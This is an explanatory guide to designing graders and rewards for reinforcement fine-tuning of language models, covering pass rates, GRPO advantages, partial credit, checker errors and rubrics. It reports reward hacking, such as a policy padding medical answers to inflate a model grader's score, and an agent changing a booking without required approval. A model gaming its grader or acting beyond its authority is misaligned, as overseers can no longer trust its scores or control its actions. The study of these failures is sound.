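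A model can learn from a grader that isn't good enough to produce a useful result. The policy gradient averages over randomness in the grader, so learning depends on each answer's mean score over many gradings. If better answers have higher means, an erratic grader still moves the policy in the right direction, but more noisily. The policy learns nothing if all answers have the same mean, even when the scores within a group differ. For example, a grader that scored each answer by coin toss would give mixed scores in 99% of groups of eight rollouts, but the updates would cancel out on average.

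A policy will learn something from any grader whose mean scores differ between answers. To learn the task, it also needs scores that are correct often enough for successful answers to score higher on average than failed ones. NVIDIA warns developers that reinforcement learning will optimise the wrong behaviour if the reward is wrong. Verifiability makes correctness much easier to establish, although it is not strictly necessary. A developer can rerun a repeatable check on a doubtful answer and see why it passed or failed.

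### Five conditions to check before training

OpenAI publishes five conditions for a suitable task, and the reasons behind them apply to any company's service.

Qualified experts should agree on the answer. In OpenAI's strict version of this test, the experts work independently and see only the instructions and information that the model will see. If two experts agree on 70% of cases and one of them wrote the reference answers, a model that always gave the other's answer would score 70%. On the remaining 30%, training would teach the model one person's habits. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* suggests rewriting the prompt, adding context or splitting the task until the experts agree.

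One of the available graders must be able to recognise success without a person reading each answer, because training produces too many answers to grade by hand. Even a small job with 200 prompts, eight rollouts per prompt and ten passes through the data produces 16,000 answers. At one minute each, a person would need nearly seven working weeks to grade them. OpenAI allows another language model to be the grader where code can't grade the answers well enough.

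The untrained model's scores should lie between the minimum and the maximum. An intermediate average can mislead, though OpenAI treats it as enough to work with. If a model scores 50% on 100 prompts because it has an even chance on each one, 99% of groups of eight attempts at a prompt will contain both successes and failures. If it scores 50% because it always solves half the prompts and never solves the rest, no group will contain both, and training will teach it nothing. Telling these cases apart requires repeated attempts at each prompt. Microsoft's *When Does RL Actually Help Fine-Tuning?* also found, in a controlled comparison of models that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, that room for improvement is not enough.

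The model must also succeed at the task some of the time. With right-or-wrong rewards, this is largely the same as the condition on scores, but the two differ when the grader gives partial credit. A model might earn anything from 0.1 to 0.3 for the layout of its answers without ever getting one right. Its scores would vary, so it would meet the condition on scores but learn only about layout.

Finally, guessing should not pay.

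A trial run tests several of these conditions at once. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) with Azure OpenAI o4-mini (Preview)* advises customers to score the model on their validation data before fine-tuning it, using the grader they intend to train with, and to choose another grader if the scores are not what they expected. OpenAI says the best candidates are tasks on which experts consistently agree and current models struggle.

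### What a lucky guess reinforces

Suppose a policy reaches the answer by sound reasoning in 20% of its rollouts and otherwise picks at random from $n$ options. Its pass rate is $0.2 + 0.8/n$, and GRPO's formula gives the advantages. For the open question, assume a guess has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being correct.

| Format | Pass rate | Share of correct answers that are guesses | Advantage of a correct answer | Average advantage of a guess |
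|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 60% | 67% | +0.82 | −0.20 |
| Four options | 40% | 50% | +1.22 | −0.31 |
| Ten options | 28% | 29% | +1.60 | −0.40 |
| Open answer | 20% | 0.4% | +2.00 | −0.50 |

On the yes/no question, two of every three rewarded rollouts are lucky guesses, and training reinforces their reasoning as strongly as sound reasoning. Guessing still has a negative average advantage, because wrong guesses receive a negative advantage. But the gap in average advantage between sound reasoning and guessing is only about 1.0, compared with 2.5 for the open question, so the training signal is weaker and noisier.

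Guessing does more harm on prompts that the policy cannot solve at all. With an open answer, over 99% of groups of eight rollouts would contain only failures, and a developer could see that the policy cannot solve the prompt. With four options, 90% of groups contain both right and wrong answers by luck alone. The reasoning in the lucky rollouts is arbitrary, so its reinforcement roughly cancels out over many samples. But the right letter is the same every time, so its reinforcement adds up, and the policy can end up memorising the answer key.

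Skewed data makes guessing even easier. If 90% of the reference answers are "yes", a policy that always answers "yes" earns 90% of the available reward. OpenAI recommends balancing the labels or giving rare ones more weight.

Real models seldom guess evenly, because they can often rule out some of the options. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, write the chance that flawed reasoning ends at the right option as

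$$(1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of pure guessing and $s$ is the model's preference for the right option despite its flawed reasoning, for instance because the wrong options are absurd. Adding options shrinks only the second term. Making the wrong options more tempting shrinks $s$.

The team tested both on MMLU-Pro, a set of questions with up to ten options, using two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On a ten-option test, Llama-3.1-8B scored 52.4% after training on two-option questions, 56.2% after four-option questions and 58.6% after ten-option questions. Some of that gain probably came from familiarity with the format, since the models did best when training and test questions had the same number of options.

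The plausibility of the wrong option mattered more for the other model, Qwen2-7B. It scored 46.7% after training on two-option questions with a randomly chosen wrong option, 47.0% with the wrong option it was most likely to choose, and 39.9% with the one it was least likely to choose. Two-option questions can therefore be usable for training, despite the 50% chance of guessing correctly, if the wrong option is plausible.

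Many developers avoid the problem by removing the options. *FEVO (2025)* converted multiple-choice finance questions into open ones, which also made it possible to build several new questions from the options of a single old one. Guo and colleagues object that conversion discards wrong options that experts designed around common misconceptions, and that rewording a question can change its meaning. Their method instead rewrites the wrong options to make them harder to eliminate, which raised average accuracy on four medical tests by about 3.2 percentage points for both models.

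### Recasting a vague task

Experts would grade an essay on "How good is this company's security?" differently. OpenAI's guide turns the same subject into a gradable task. The model receives narrow questions about a fictional company, such as whether it has a dedicated security team, and must answer from the company's written policy. It returns two labelled fields, a verdict of "yes", "no" or "needs review" and a short explanation. A program compares the verdict with the reference answer, a language model scores the explanation from 0 to 1, and each score counts for half the reward.

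The label "needs review" lets experts agree on a verdict when the document doesn't settle the question. The fictional policy describes how the company encrypts stored data but does not mention data in transit. Experts who had to answer "yes" or "no" would have to guess what the company does, but they can all agree that the policy leaves this open. Splitting the reward between the verdict and the explanation also limits the benefit of a lucky guess, because a guessed verdict with a worthless explanation gets at most half the marks.

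Narrowing the task limits what the model learns. A model trained on these questions learns to find out what a policy covers, which is useful for filling in a customer's security questionnaire, but it does not learn to judge whether the policy is any good.

The customer cases in OpenAI's use-case guide involve similar choices. One customer's model wires up verification IP, ready-made components for testing chip designs. OpenAI says success in such coding tasks usually means the code compiles, passes tests or fits a set format. Another model assigns ICD-10 codes, the standard diagnosis codes, so it must choose from a fixed list instead of describing the condition freely. A third extracts passages that support a legal claim. For extraction, OpenAI recommends scores such as F1, which here would combine the share of the correct passage that the answer includes with the share of the answer that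 belongs to the correct passage. The companies themselves report the performance figures for cases like these, such as Accordance's 40% gain on tax work, and a vendor has little reason to publicise the customers for whom the method failed.

*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation (2025)* also turns open-ended tasks into multiple-choice ones. It shows the model two responses and asks which is better, so a program only has to check whether the model answered A or B. But the model can again guess correctly 50% of the time, and the training directly teaches it to judge responses rather than write them.

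### Checking what an agent leaves behind

When the task is to do something, such as change a hotel booking, the outcome exists outside the model's answer and a program can inspect it there. ThinkingBox, a Microsoft system that Kundu (2026), in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*, presented in October, grades AI agents in this way. (An agent is a model that acts over several steps by using tools.)

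Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who asks for a quiet room. Each attempt starts from the same made-up records, including a booking with no special requests and an open support ticket. Another language model plays the traveller and gives the booking reference only when the agent asks for it. After the conversation, a program compares the database with the expected end state. The attempt passes only if the request is on the booking, the ticket is closed with the right resolution and nothing else has changed.

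An agent fails if it tells the traveller that it has added the request but hasn't done so. It may look up records in any order or retry a failed step, because the program doesn't check how it reached the result. The agent must also say that the room is subject to availability. The database doesn't record whether it said this, so a judge model answers a single yes/no question about the agent's reply.

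Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, used these verdicts as rewards, giving an attempt 1 if it passed every check and 0 otherwise. They trained the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B with GRPO on 187 tasks. To select these tasks, they ran the model on a larger pool and kept those with an estimated pass rate between about 8% and 90%. After training, the model's average success rate on the 507 separate tasks of the ThinkingBox benchmark rose from 51.7% to 60.8%.

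Training made the model more consistent on tasks it could already do, but did not extend its abilities to new ones. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) reports that after 50 training steps, the number of tasks the model passed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107. In one of these tasks, a traveller wants to switch a $1,450 booking to a cheaper room, which requires a manager's approval. The original model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, and the trained model never did. But the number of tasks the model passed at least once fell slightly, from 453 to 446, according to PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of Microsoft's training post.

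PyTorchKR also points out a disagreement about how far the results generalise. Microsoft's post described the benchmark as outside the distribution of the training tasks, but the notes published with the code described it as new tasks from the same business domains and explicitly disclaimed the out-of-distribution claim.

ThinkingBox checks each task's end state against the only acceptable one, so Li and colleagues left out cases with several defensible resolutions. In 477 of the 507 tasks, nothing checks what the agent tells the customer, so an agent could make the right change, describe it wrongly and still earn full marks.

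The grader must also distinguish the agent's failures from infrastructure failures. According to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*, ThinkingBox reports infrastructure failures separately and never counts them as failed attempts. Otherwise, training would discourage whatever the agent was doing when a server crashed.

### The verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), AI researcher Jason Wei observes that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, while a claim that a new diet is healthy takes a minute to make but years to test. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify.

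Wei breaks verifiability down into five properties: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results correlate closely with quality, and solutions are easy to rank by quality. Developers can often add these properties by preparing material in advance. Anyone with the answer key can easily check a competition problem, and good test cases let people check code without reading it. *Rethinking verifiability* distinguishes a coding task that comes with its own tests from a mathematics problem that only someone with the answer can check. Such mathematics problems are suitable for training, but the answer key doesn't help with new problems whose answers nobody knows.

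Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as he notes, benchmarks that are hard to verify tend not to become popular, so there are few to compare with. A better example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. It has improved on known results for problems such as fitting 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger one, where a program can measure every attempt exactly.

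"Proportional" is too strong, though, because equally checkable tasks can differ enormously in how easily a model learns them. Guessing a random 20-character password is an extreme case. Checking a guess is instant and never wrong, but each failure gives no hint about what to try next, so reinforcement learning would make no progress. The task has every property on Wei's list except the last.

ThinkingBox provides a less artificial test because Li and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. On the benchmark's tasks from a fictional bank's IT support desk, the 27-billion-parameter model started at 47.9% and gained 14.5 percentage points, while the smaller model started at 1.2% and gained 1.2 points. On retail tasks, the smaller model rose from 19.9% to 41.9%. The checks cannot explain the gap between the two models on the IT tasks, because both were tested on the same tasks with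 the same checks. Starting ability may not explain the whole gap either, because their training tasks and settings differed. OpenAI's conditions include the model's current success rate, which is not among Wei's five properties.

Models can also learn from tasks that are hard to verify. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) reports reinforcement learning on professional work such as due-diligence memos and chronologies for lawsuits, which no simple program can check. By the company's own measurements, training raised the model's scores on all six benchmarks of such work, by an average of 4.1 points. The tasks were still gradable, but Paper Instruments argues that open-ended work needs a reward designed for each task, whereas one exact-match program can grade thousands of mathematics problems.

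## Writing a grader that separates better answers from worse

A developer who has a reference answer or an executable test can build a grader by checking each attempt against it. The grader must score better answers higher, which is hard because programs can easily compare text but are bad at comparing meaning.

### Four kinds of comparison

OpenAI's *Graders* documents the basic types, most of which Microsoft offers too.

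| Grader | What goes in | Score | What it misses | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String check | The answer and the reference text | 0 or 1 | Correct answers in different words | Almost none |
| Text similarity | The answer and the reference text | 0 to 1 | Meaning | Almost none |
| Code execution | The answer, the data stored with the prompt and a checking program | Any number the program returns | Anything the program doesn't test | Milliseconds to minutes |
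| Model comparison | The answer, the reference and marking instructions | A number in a set range | Whatever the grading model misjudges | Seconds |

OpenAI's exact string check is case-sensitive, so "paris" fails when the reference is "Paris". A looser setting passes any answer that contains the reference, including "Paris or Lyon".

A text-similarity grader gives credit for near misses, but it measures nearness in letters or words. OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), a worked example on medical questions, starts with such a grader. The grader gave 0.82 to "gallstone ileus" where the reference was "gall stone ileus", which differs only by a space. It gave 0.48 to "hypopituitarism" where the reference was "pituitary adenoma", largely because the two terms share a string of letters.

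A checking program can test what an answer does instead of how it looks, but it catches only the errors it tests for. In *OceanCoder*, Xue, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write simulation programs for offshore engineering. One task was to simulate lowering a 65-tonne payload to the seabed. The model's program ran to completion, but it had changed the properties of the lifting lines, and its predicted moment of contact was off by 0.93 seconds, when the task allowed an error of 0.01. A grader that checked only whether the program ran would have passed it. The team's grader also compares the simulated system with the specification, confirms that the required analyses finished, and checks the numerical results.

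A model grader can match "valproic acid" with "valproate", two names for the same drug, while the other three types of grader need a list of synonyms to do so. It is also the slowest type. In a sample job that OpenAI documents, a model grader averaged 2.7 seconds per call and made about 500 calls in a single training step. These calls would have taken 22 minutes one after another, but because they ran in parallel, the whole step took 12 minutes.

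Microsoft recommends using the simplest grader that works, and using a model as the grader only where fixed rules are not enough. It suggests starting with the cheapest grading model and moving to a stronger one once the marking instructions are stable. The stronger model may score the same answers differently, so the developer has to repeat any tests of the grader after the switch.

### Adding and multiplying partial scores

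Many tasks need more than one comparison. For example, the grader for OpenAI's security questionnaire splits the reward equally between the verdict and the explanation. The policy of Copernicus, the fictional company in the questionnaire, doesn't specify whether it encrypts data in transit, so the right verdict on that question is "needs review".

The grading prompt for explanations defines five levels: 1 for a fully correct explanation, 0.75 for minor omissions, 0.5 for partly correct or speculative statements, 0.25 for serious inaccuracy, and 0 for one that is wrong or irrelevant. It also scores four sample explanations of the encryption question. Suppose that four rollouts give explanations like these, each with the wrong verdict:

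| Verdict | Explanation, in brief | Explanation score | Reward, adding halves | Advantage, adding halves | Reward, multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Copernicus encrypts stored data; transit needs checking | 1 | 0.5 | +1.52 | 0 |
| Yes | Copernicus encrypts data in transit and at rest | 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.17 | 0 |
| Yes | Encryption protects all data | 0.25 | 0.125 | −0.51 | 0 |
| No | Copernicus doesn't encrypt data in transit | 0 | 0 | −1.18 | 0 |

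A pass/fail grader that checked only the verdict would give all four rollouts 0, and the model would learn nothing from the group. Partial credit for the explanation makes the scores differ, so GRPO can update the model. But the update makes the whole first rollout more likely, including its wrong verdict.

If training continues this way, the policy can reach an average reward of 0.5 by writing perfect explanations alongside verdicts that are always wrong. A policy that always gave the right verdict with a worthless explanation would also average 0.5. Both look the same on the overall reward curve, so a developer has to check the separate curve for each grader, which OpenAI's service provides.

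Multiplying the two scores prevents this, because a wrong verdict makes the whole reward 0. But it also removes the spread between the four rollouts, which all earn 0, as they would under the pass/fail grader.

Once the policy always gets the verdict right, the additive formula gives a reward of 0.5 plus half the explanation score, and the multiplicative formula gives the explanation score itself. GRPO cancels any uniform shift or scaling of the rewards, so both formulas produce the same advantages.

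The same property allows a compromise. If the verdict counts for 0.9 and the explanation for 0.1, a group with only wrong verdicts has the same advantages as in the table, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the smaller weight. But a wrong verdict can no longer earn more than 0.1, and a right one dominates any group in which it appears. Suppose that the third rollout had answered "needs review" with the same weak explanation:

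| Rollout | Advantage, 0.5 and 0.5 | Advantage, 0.9 and 0.1 | Advantage, multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict, explanation 1 | +0.65 | −0.44 | −0.58 |
| Wrong verdict, explanation 0.5 | −0.39 | −0.57 | −0.58 |
| Right verdict, explanation 0.25 | +1.17 | +1.72 | +1.73 |
| Wrong verdict, explanation 0 | −1.43 | −0.71 | −0.58 |

With equal weights, training still reinforces a wrong verdict more than half as strongly as the right one, whereas with the 0.9 and 0.1 weights it reinforces only the right one. The compromise works less well under RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the small weight would produce small updates.

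Some published graders give much more credit to failed answers. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) trains a model to write programs and gives a total of 0.2 for valid Python, 0.4 if the program also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it also prints anything. Only the remaining 0.4 depends on the tests, so a one-line program that prints "hello" earns 0.6 on every problem.

### When partial credit helps

OpenAI advises customers to write graders that produce "a smooth score, not a pass/fail stamp", so that the algorithm can detect which changes improve an answer. Only some experiments support this advice.

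Xue and colleagues found that a graded reward worked better than a pass/fail one. Their graded reward had four levels, depending on how far a simulation program got through the checks. On a benchmark of 665 tasks, the model completed 46.77% after supervised fine-tuning alone, 46.47% after further training with the pass/fail reward, and 51.43% after further training with the graded reward. The graded reward produced a learning signal in 142 of 438 groups, compared with 118 for pass/fail.

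Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, ran the closest thing to a direct test. They trained models on programming problems with 16 rollouts per problem and compared a reward of 1 for passing every test with a reward equal to the share of tests passed. The table gives the average success rate on two sets of new problems:

| Model and algorithm | One attempt, pass/fail | One attempt, share of tests | 16 attempts, pass/fail | 16 attempts, share of tests |
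|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Partial credit sped up early training in the first of these set-ups but didn't raise the final result, and with 16 attempts it did slightly worse in all four set-ups. A lack of spread in the rewards was not the cause, because among groups whose scores were not all identical, 77.5% contained at least three different rewards.

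Li and colleagues argue that the share of tests a program passes is a poor measure of how close it is to being correct. A brute-force program may pass most tests but have no chance of passing the rest, while a nearly correct program with a small bug may fail almost all of them. When no rollout passes every test, the updates from partly successful programs point in different directions and tend to cancel out.

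Tests also differ in difficulty, and *Beyond Binary* (2026) shows that simply counting them biases the score. If 18 of a problem's 20 tests are easy, a program that handles none of the hard cases still earns 0.9. The paper corrects for this by weighting the tests. *RefineRL* (2026) instead counts the tests passed before the first failure and squares their share of the total, so getting halfway earns 0.25 and getting nine tenths of the way earns 0.81. However, Li and colleagues gave harder tests more weight and still saw no consistent gain over pass/fail.

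Partial credit can even hold a policy back. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified policy in which each answer $y$ has its own adjustable score, and a higher score makes the answer more probable. In the simplest case, training changes that score at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $V$ the policy's average reward. Suppose that the policy gives a half-right answer 20% of the time, a fully right one 1% of the time, and otherwise a wrong one. If the half-right answer earns 0.5, the average reward is 0.11. The half-right answer's score then grows at 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.078 and the right answer's at 0.01 × 0.89 = 0.0089, nearly nine times more slowly. As the policy settles on the half-right answer, the average reward approaches 0.5, which also reduces the advantage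 of the right one. With a pass/fail reward, the right answer's score would grow at about 0.0099 and the half-right answer's would fall.

Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can stay near such mediocre answers for an arbitrarily long time. In their experiments with language models, when an answer had to satisfy two constraints and each was worth 0.5, a model could end up learning only the easier one, whereas with a pass/fail reward it learned both. The risk arises when the policy is noticeably more likely to give partly correct answers than fully correct ones. Developers are also most tempted to offer partial credit in this situation.

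In other cases the choice hardly matters. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trained a small model to answer questions using tools, once with a reward for exact matches and once with a reward for word overlap. Average accuracy was 48.0% with the first and 48.2% with the second.

Much of this variation comes from how closely the partial score follows the real goal. Verma considers box overlap one of the safest partial scores. The model draws a rectangle around an object in a picture, and the reward is the area shared by the drawn and true rectangles, divided by the total area they cover. The model can raise this reward only by locating the object better. In Verma's run, the average overlap rose from 0.32 to a peak of 0.88 and ended at 0.79. Word overlap with a reference answer follows the goal less closely. For one of Verma's search agents, the average word-overlap reward stayed at 0.50 while the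 share of exactly right answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

If the policy already succeeds on a fair number of prompts, pass/fail grading is the better starting point, because some groups will contain both successes and failures anyway and the reward can't pull the policy towards partial answers. Partial credit is worth its risks when successes are too rare to produce such groups, as long as each higher score brings the policy closer to a complete answer.

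### Correct answers that score zero

The survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) divides an answer checker's work into three stages: extracting the final answer from the text, converting it to a standard form, and testing whether it is equivalent to the reference. An error at any stage can cause the grader to give a correct answer a score of zero.

In the multiplication example, two of the eight rollouts correctly ended in 408. If one of them wrote "408." and the checker rejected the full stop, only the other would count as a success. The accepted rollout's advantage would be +2.65 and the rejected one's −0.38, the same as for a wrong answer. As long as the checker accepts some correct rollouts, the policy can learn the accepted format along with the arithmetic. If the checker rejects them all, every reward is zero, so the policy learns neither.

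Checkers often reject correct answers. *TinyV* (2025) found that 38.5% of the answers one checker had marked wrong were correct, mostly because the answer or the reference contained ordinary language. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives units as another cause, such as when the answer is "3 hours" and the reference omits the unit or uses a different one.

Verma recommends three precautions. The prompt should tell the model to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box. The extractor should return nothing if it doesn't find exactly one box, instead of searching the text for a possible answer. And the grader should compare values rather than strings, so that 1/2 matches 0.5.

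The second precaution is needed because a fallback such as "take the last number" extracts something from nearly every response, even one that never reaches an answer. Verma ran into this problem when evaluating a Qwen3 model with a limit of 512 tokens. The model used all of them on reasoning before it reached the box, so the fallback picked up a number from the middle of the working and made the model appear broken. The model scored 90.5% when Verma raised the limit to 2,048 tokens, switched off the reasoning mode and accepted only boxed answers.

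Length limits can ruin training in the same way. In Verma's first run on Countdown, an arithmetic game, the limit was 256 tokens and every rollout hit it. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% did, and the average reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3.

The grader can also fail. OpenAI's service gives a score of 0 if a Python grader crashes or a model grader returns something other than a number, so a bug in the grader looks like a wrong answer. Microsoft warns that if the grader looks for a field called "capital" when the data calls it "reference_answer", the job may "fail silently or score incorrectly." OpenAI reports separate counts of grader errors and unparseable responses. A few parsing failures early in training are normal, and requiring the model to fill in fixed fields, as the security questionnaire does, prevents most of them.

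Some developers add a small reward for using the right format, but a struggling model may learn only the format from it. To prevent this, Verma multiplies the format score by the correctness score, so that formatting alone earns no reward. But as with the security questionnaire, multiplying also gives every answer in a group of wrong answers the same score. A short round of supervised fine-tuning is a safer way to teach the format.

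Sometimes the correct format is what the model needs to learn. Red Hat's *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards with training hub* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to produce tool calls that software could execute. When asked about the weather in Dublin, the original model described calling the weather tool and then made up a temperature. After five rounds of GRPO, it wrote the actual call. Red Hat reports that accuracy rose from 33% to 67%, but the test had only three prompts, so this one answer accounts for the entire improvement.

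### Testing a grader before training

A developer can calibrate a grader on answers of known quality before training. OpenAI's procedure begins with a collection of prompts, answers from models and experts, and the grades that experts would give. The developer then checks that the grader ranks the answers correctly. For the encryption question, an explanation that points out the gap in the policy should score above one that assumes encryption, which should score above one that denies it. If the ranking is wrong, the developer rewrites the grading prompt, adds the troublesome answers to the collection and tries again.

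The gaps between scores matter as well as the order, because a model can learn slowly even from a grader that ranks answers perfectly. For example, scores of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.10 put the three explanations in the right order but hardly distinguish the first two.

With a model grader, the developer should also score each answer several times to check whether the scores are consistent, though consistent scores can still be wrong. Suppose repeated scores for the same answer vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the true scores of two answers differ by 0.25, grading each once will put them in the wrong order about 4% of the time, assuming the errors follow a bell curve. If they differ by 0.05, this happens 36% of the time. Distinctions finer than the grader's variation mostly add noise, so a coarser scale may work just as well.

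*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes a test for rule-based checkers that needs no human grades. The test rewrites a reference answer in ways that cannot change its value, such as adding a full stop or writing a fraction as a decimal, so any rejection is an error. It also makes changes that do alter the value, such as adding one, so any acceptance is an error. Xin applied 43 such rewrites to about 5,000 reference answers and ran the results through four widely used checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent versions. Most of one checker's failures came from spaces and punctuation.

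The test also exposed an error that would be hard to find by reading examples. One checker accepted any number within 0.01% of the reference. Since one is 0.01% of 10,000, the checker accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and rejected every such answer when the reference was smaller. This tolerance might be reasonable for measurements, but it rewards wrong answers to counting problems.

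Xin recommends counting crashes separately from rejections. The checker with the tolerance problem returned no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent answers but accepted all the others. A developer who saw only the overall failure rate might loosen the comparison, even though the checker's fault was in reading the input.

### OpenAI's medical example

*Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* describes three graders for one task. The model o4-mini reads a patient description and answers a question about the case with a single phrase, such as a diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI used 100 cases for training and another 100 for testing.

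The first grader gave 85% of the weight to word overlap with the reference answer and 15% to an exact match. Before training, o4-mini scored about 0.58 on the training cases, and its scores varied a lot between answers, but the reward stagnated during training. OpenAI concluded that the signal "wasn't rich enough". Judging by the sample scores, this seems to be because much of the variation came from how the answers were worded rather than whether they were medically right.

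The second grader was a model, GPT-4.1, with instructions to add up points: 0.15 for an exact match, 0.35 for a clinical synonym, 0.35 for a disease of the same family and 0.15 for a partial overlap in terms. OpenAI tested it on the original model's answers, using o3 in place of medical experts, and adjusted the grader until the rankings looked right. During training, the policy learned to score higher by padding its single-phrase answer with synonyms, doses and treatment plans, and scores rose by as much as 20 to 30 points without any gain in accuracy. The test before training did not reveal this because the original model seldom wrote such answers.

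For the third grader, OpenAI added the padded answers to the test collection. Under the new instructions, the grader assigns each answer one of six levels, from an exact or synonymous match (1.00) through a wrong subtype of the right disease (0.45) to an unrelated answer (0). This level accounts for 90% of the score and spelling similarity for 10%. For example, "Crohn disease" scores 0.308 when the reference is "ulcerative colitis", a different disease of the same organ system.

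The instructions still contain a contradiction. An answer should lose 0.05 if it leaves out an important word such as "acute", but the worked example scores "pancreatitis" at 0.843 against the reference "acute pancreatitis". With the deduction, the score should be 0.793. Checking a grading prompt's examples against its rules takes minutes and would have caught this error.

OpenAI ran each model three times on the 100 test cases and scored the answers with the third grader:

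| Model | Average score | Range over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.67 | 0.65–0.68 |
| o3 | 0.68 | 0.65–0.71 |
| o4-mini after training | 0.72 | 0.71–0.72 |

The gain of about five points is consistent across runs, but it was measured with the same grader the model was trained against, and no medical expert checked the result. The trained model also used over four times as many reasoning tokens, 1,820 per answer instead of 424.

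OpenAI's further evidence, a distribution of scores before and after training, is weaker than it appears because OpenAI seems to have plotted the first grader's scores by mistake. OpenAI concludes in the guide that the shift in scores reflects "stronger medical reasoning", but the printed counts imply averages of around 0.6, with the trained model slightly lower, which doesn't fit the table. The third grader's scores have three decimal places, while the individual scores printed nearby have far more, and several match the word-overlap formula.

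### Two graders built in 2026

*Why SFT learned the words but GRPO learned the rules* (Leung, 2026) describes a grader for a company's private system of equipment names. In that system, the correct name for a supply air static pressure setpoint is SPS. After supervised fine-tuning, the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 had learned this name but often answered "SupplyAirStaticPressureSetpoint", in the style of public naming conventions. The grader is about 250 lines of code and scores different kinds of question differently. When the model is asked for the name that matches a description, a right answer scores +1.0 and a wrong one −0.8. If the equipment isn't in the system, saying so scores +1.0 and confidently giving another item's name scores −1.0. Hedging lowers the score by 0.2.

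| Training | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|
| GRPO only | 58.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 67.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | 83.3% |

The share of correct refusals for unknown equipment rose from 60% to 86.7%. Leung doesn't give the size of the test, but the percentages would fit 90 questions, 15 of them about unknown equipment. In that case, the improvement is four more correct refusals.

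Leung credits the uneven rewards and penalties. This is doubtful under standard GRPO when a question has only two possible scores, because rewards of +1.0 and −0.8 then give the same advantages as 1 and 0. The values matter only when a third score is possible, such as for a right answer with a hedge. More probably, the grader helped by recognising the company's names and by treating a refusal as a correct answer, which a plain comparison with a table of names would not do.

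Dumitru, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*, needed partial credit for a different reason. Their model seldom finished a task. Each task required a long series of tool calls, for example to compare support tickets from two months. Experts wrote checklists that gave the essential steps, often with the correct value, such as 15 billing tickets in the first part of November. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, marked each item passed or failed, and the reward was the share of essential items passed. An attempt that completed three of five essential steps earned 0.6 instead of 0.

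After training on 3,000 tasks, the share of test tasks on which Qwen2.5-14B passed at least three quarters of the checklist rose from 7.7% to 17.3%. The team didn't train a comparison model with an all-or-nothing reward, but it estimates that over 85% of attempts fell short of a full solution, so such a reward would have left most batches without a training signal. The checklists give some credit even when the model makes little progress. In the published sample, the model earned marks for choosing the right tool and searching for the right tag, then looked up the wrong ticket and reported that billing tickets had fallen by 100%.

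## Grading tasks that have no reference answer

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve essays, medical advice and research reports, which have no single right answer and which no program can mark. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of language-model use is open-ended. If models can learn such tasks by reinforcement, a gradable outcome may seem unnecessary.

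Every method for training on these tasks still gives each rollout a score, and the policy learns only from differences between the scores. A score may come from a checklist, another model's rating, a comparison between rollouts, a vote or a formal proof. What the policy learns depends on how closely the scores match the quality of the work.

### Rubrics

A rubric splits quality into separate criteria, and a language model judges an answer against them. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each prompt its own rubric. In the simplest version, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

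$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. If the only criterion is that the answer matches the reference answer, the formula becomes the pass/fail reward of RLVR.

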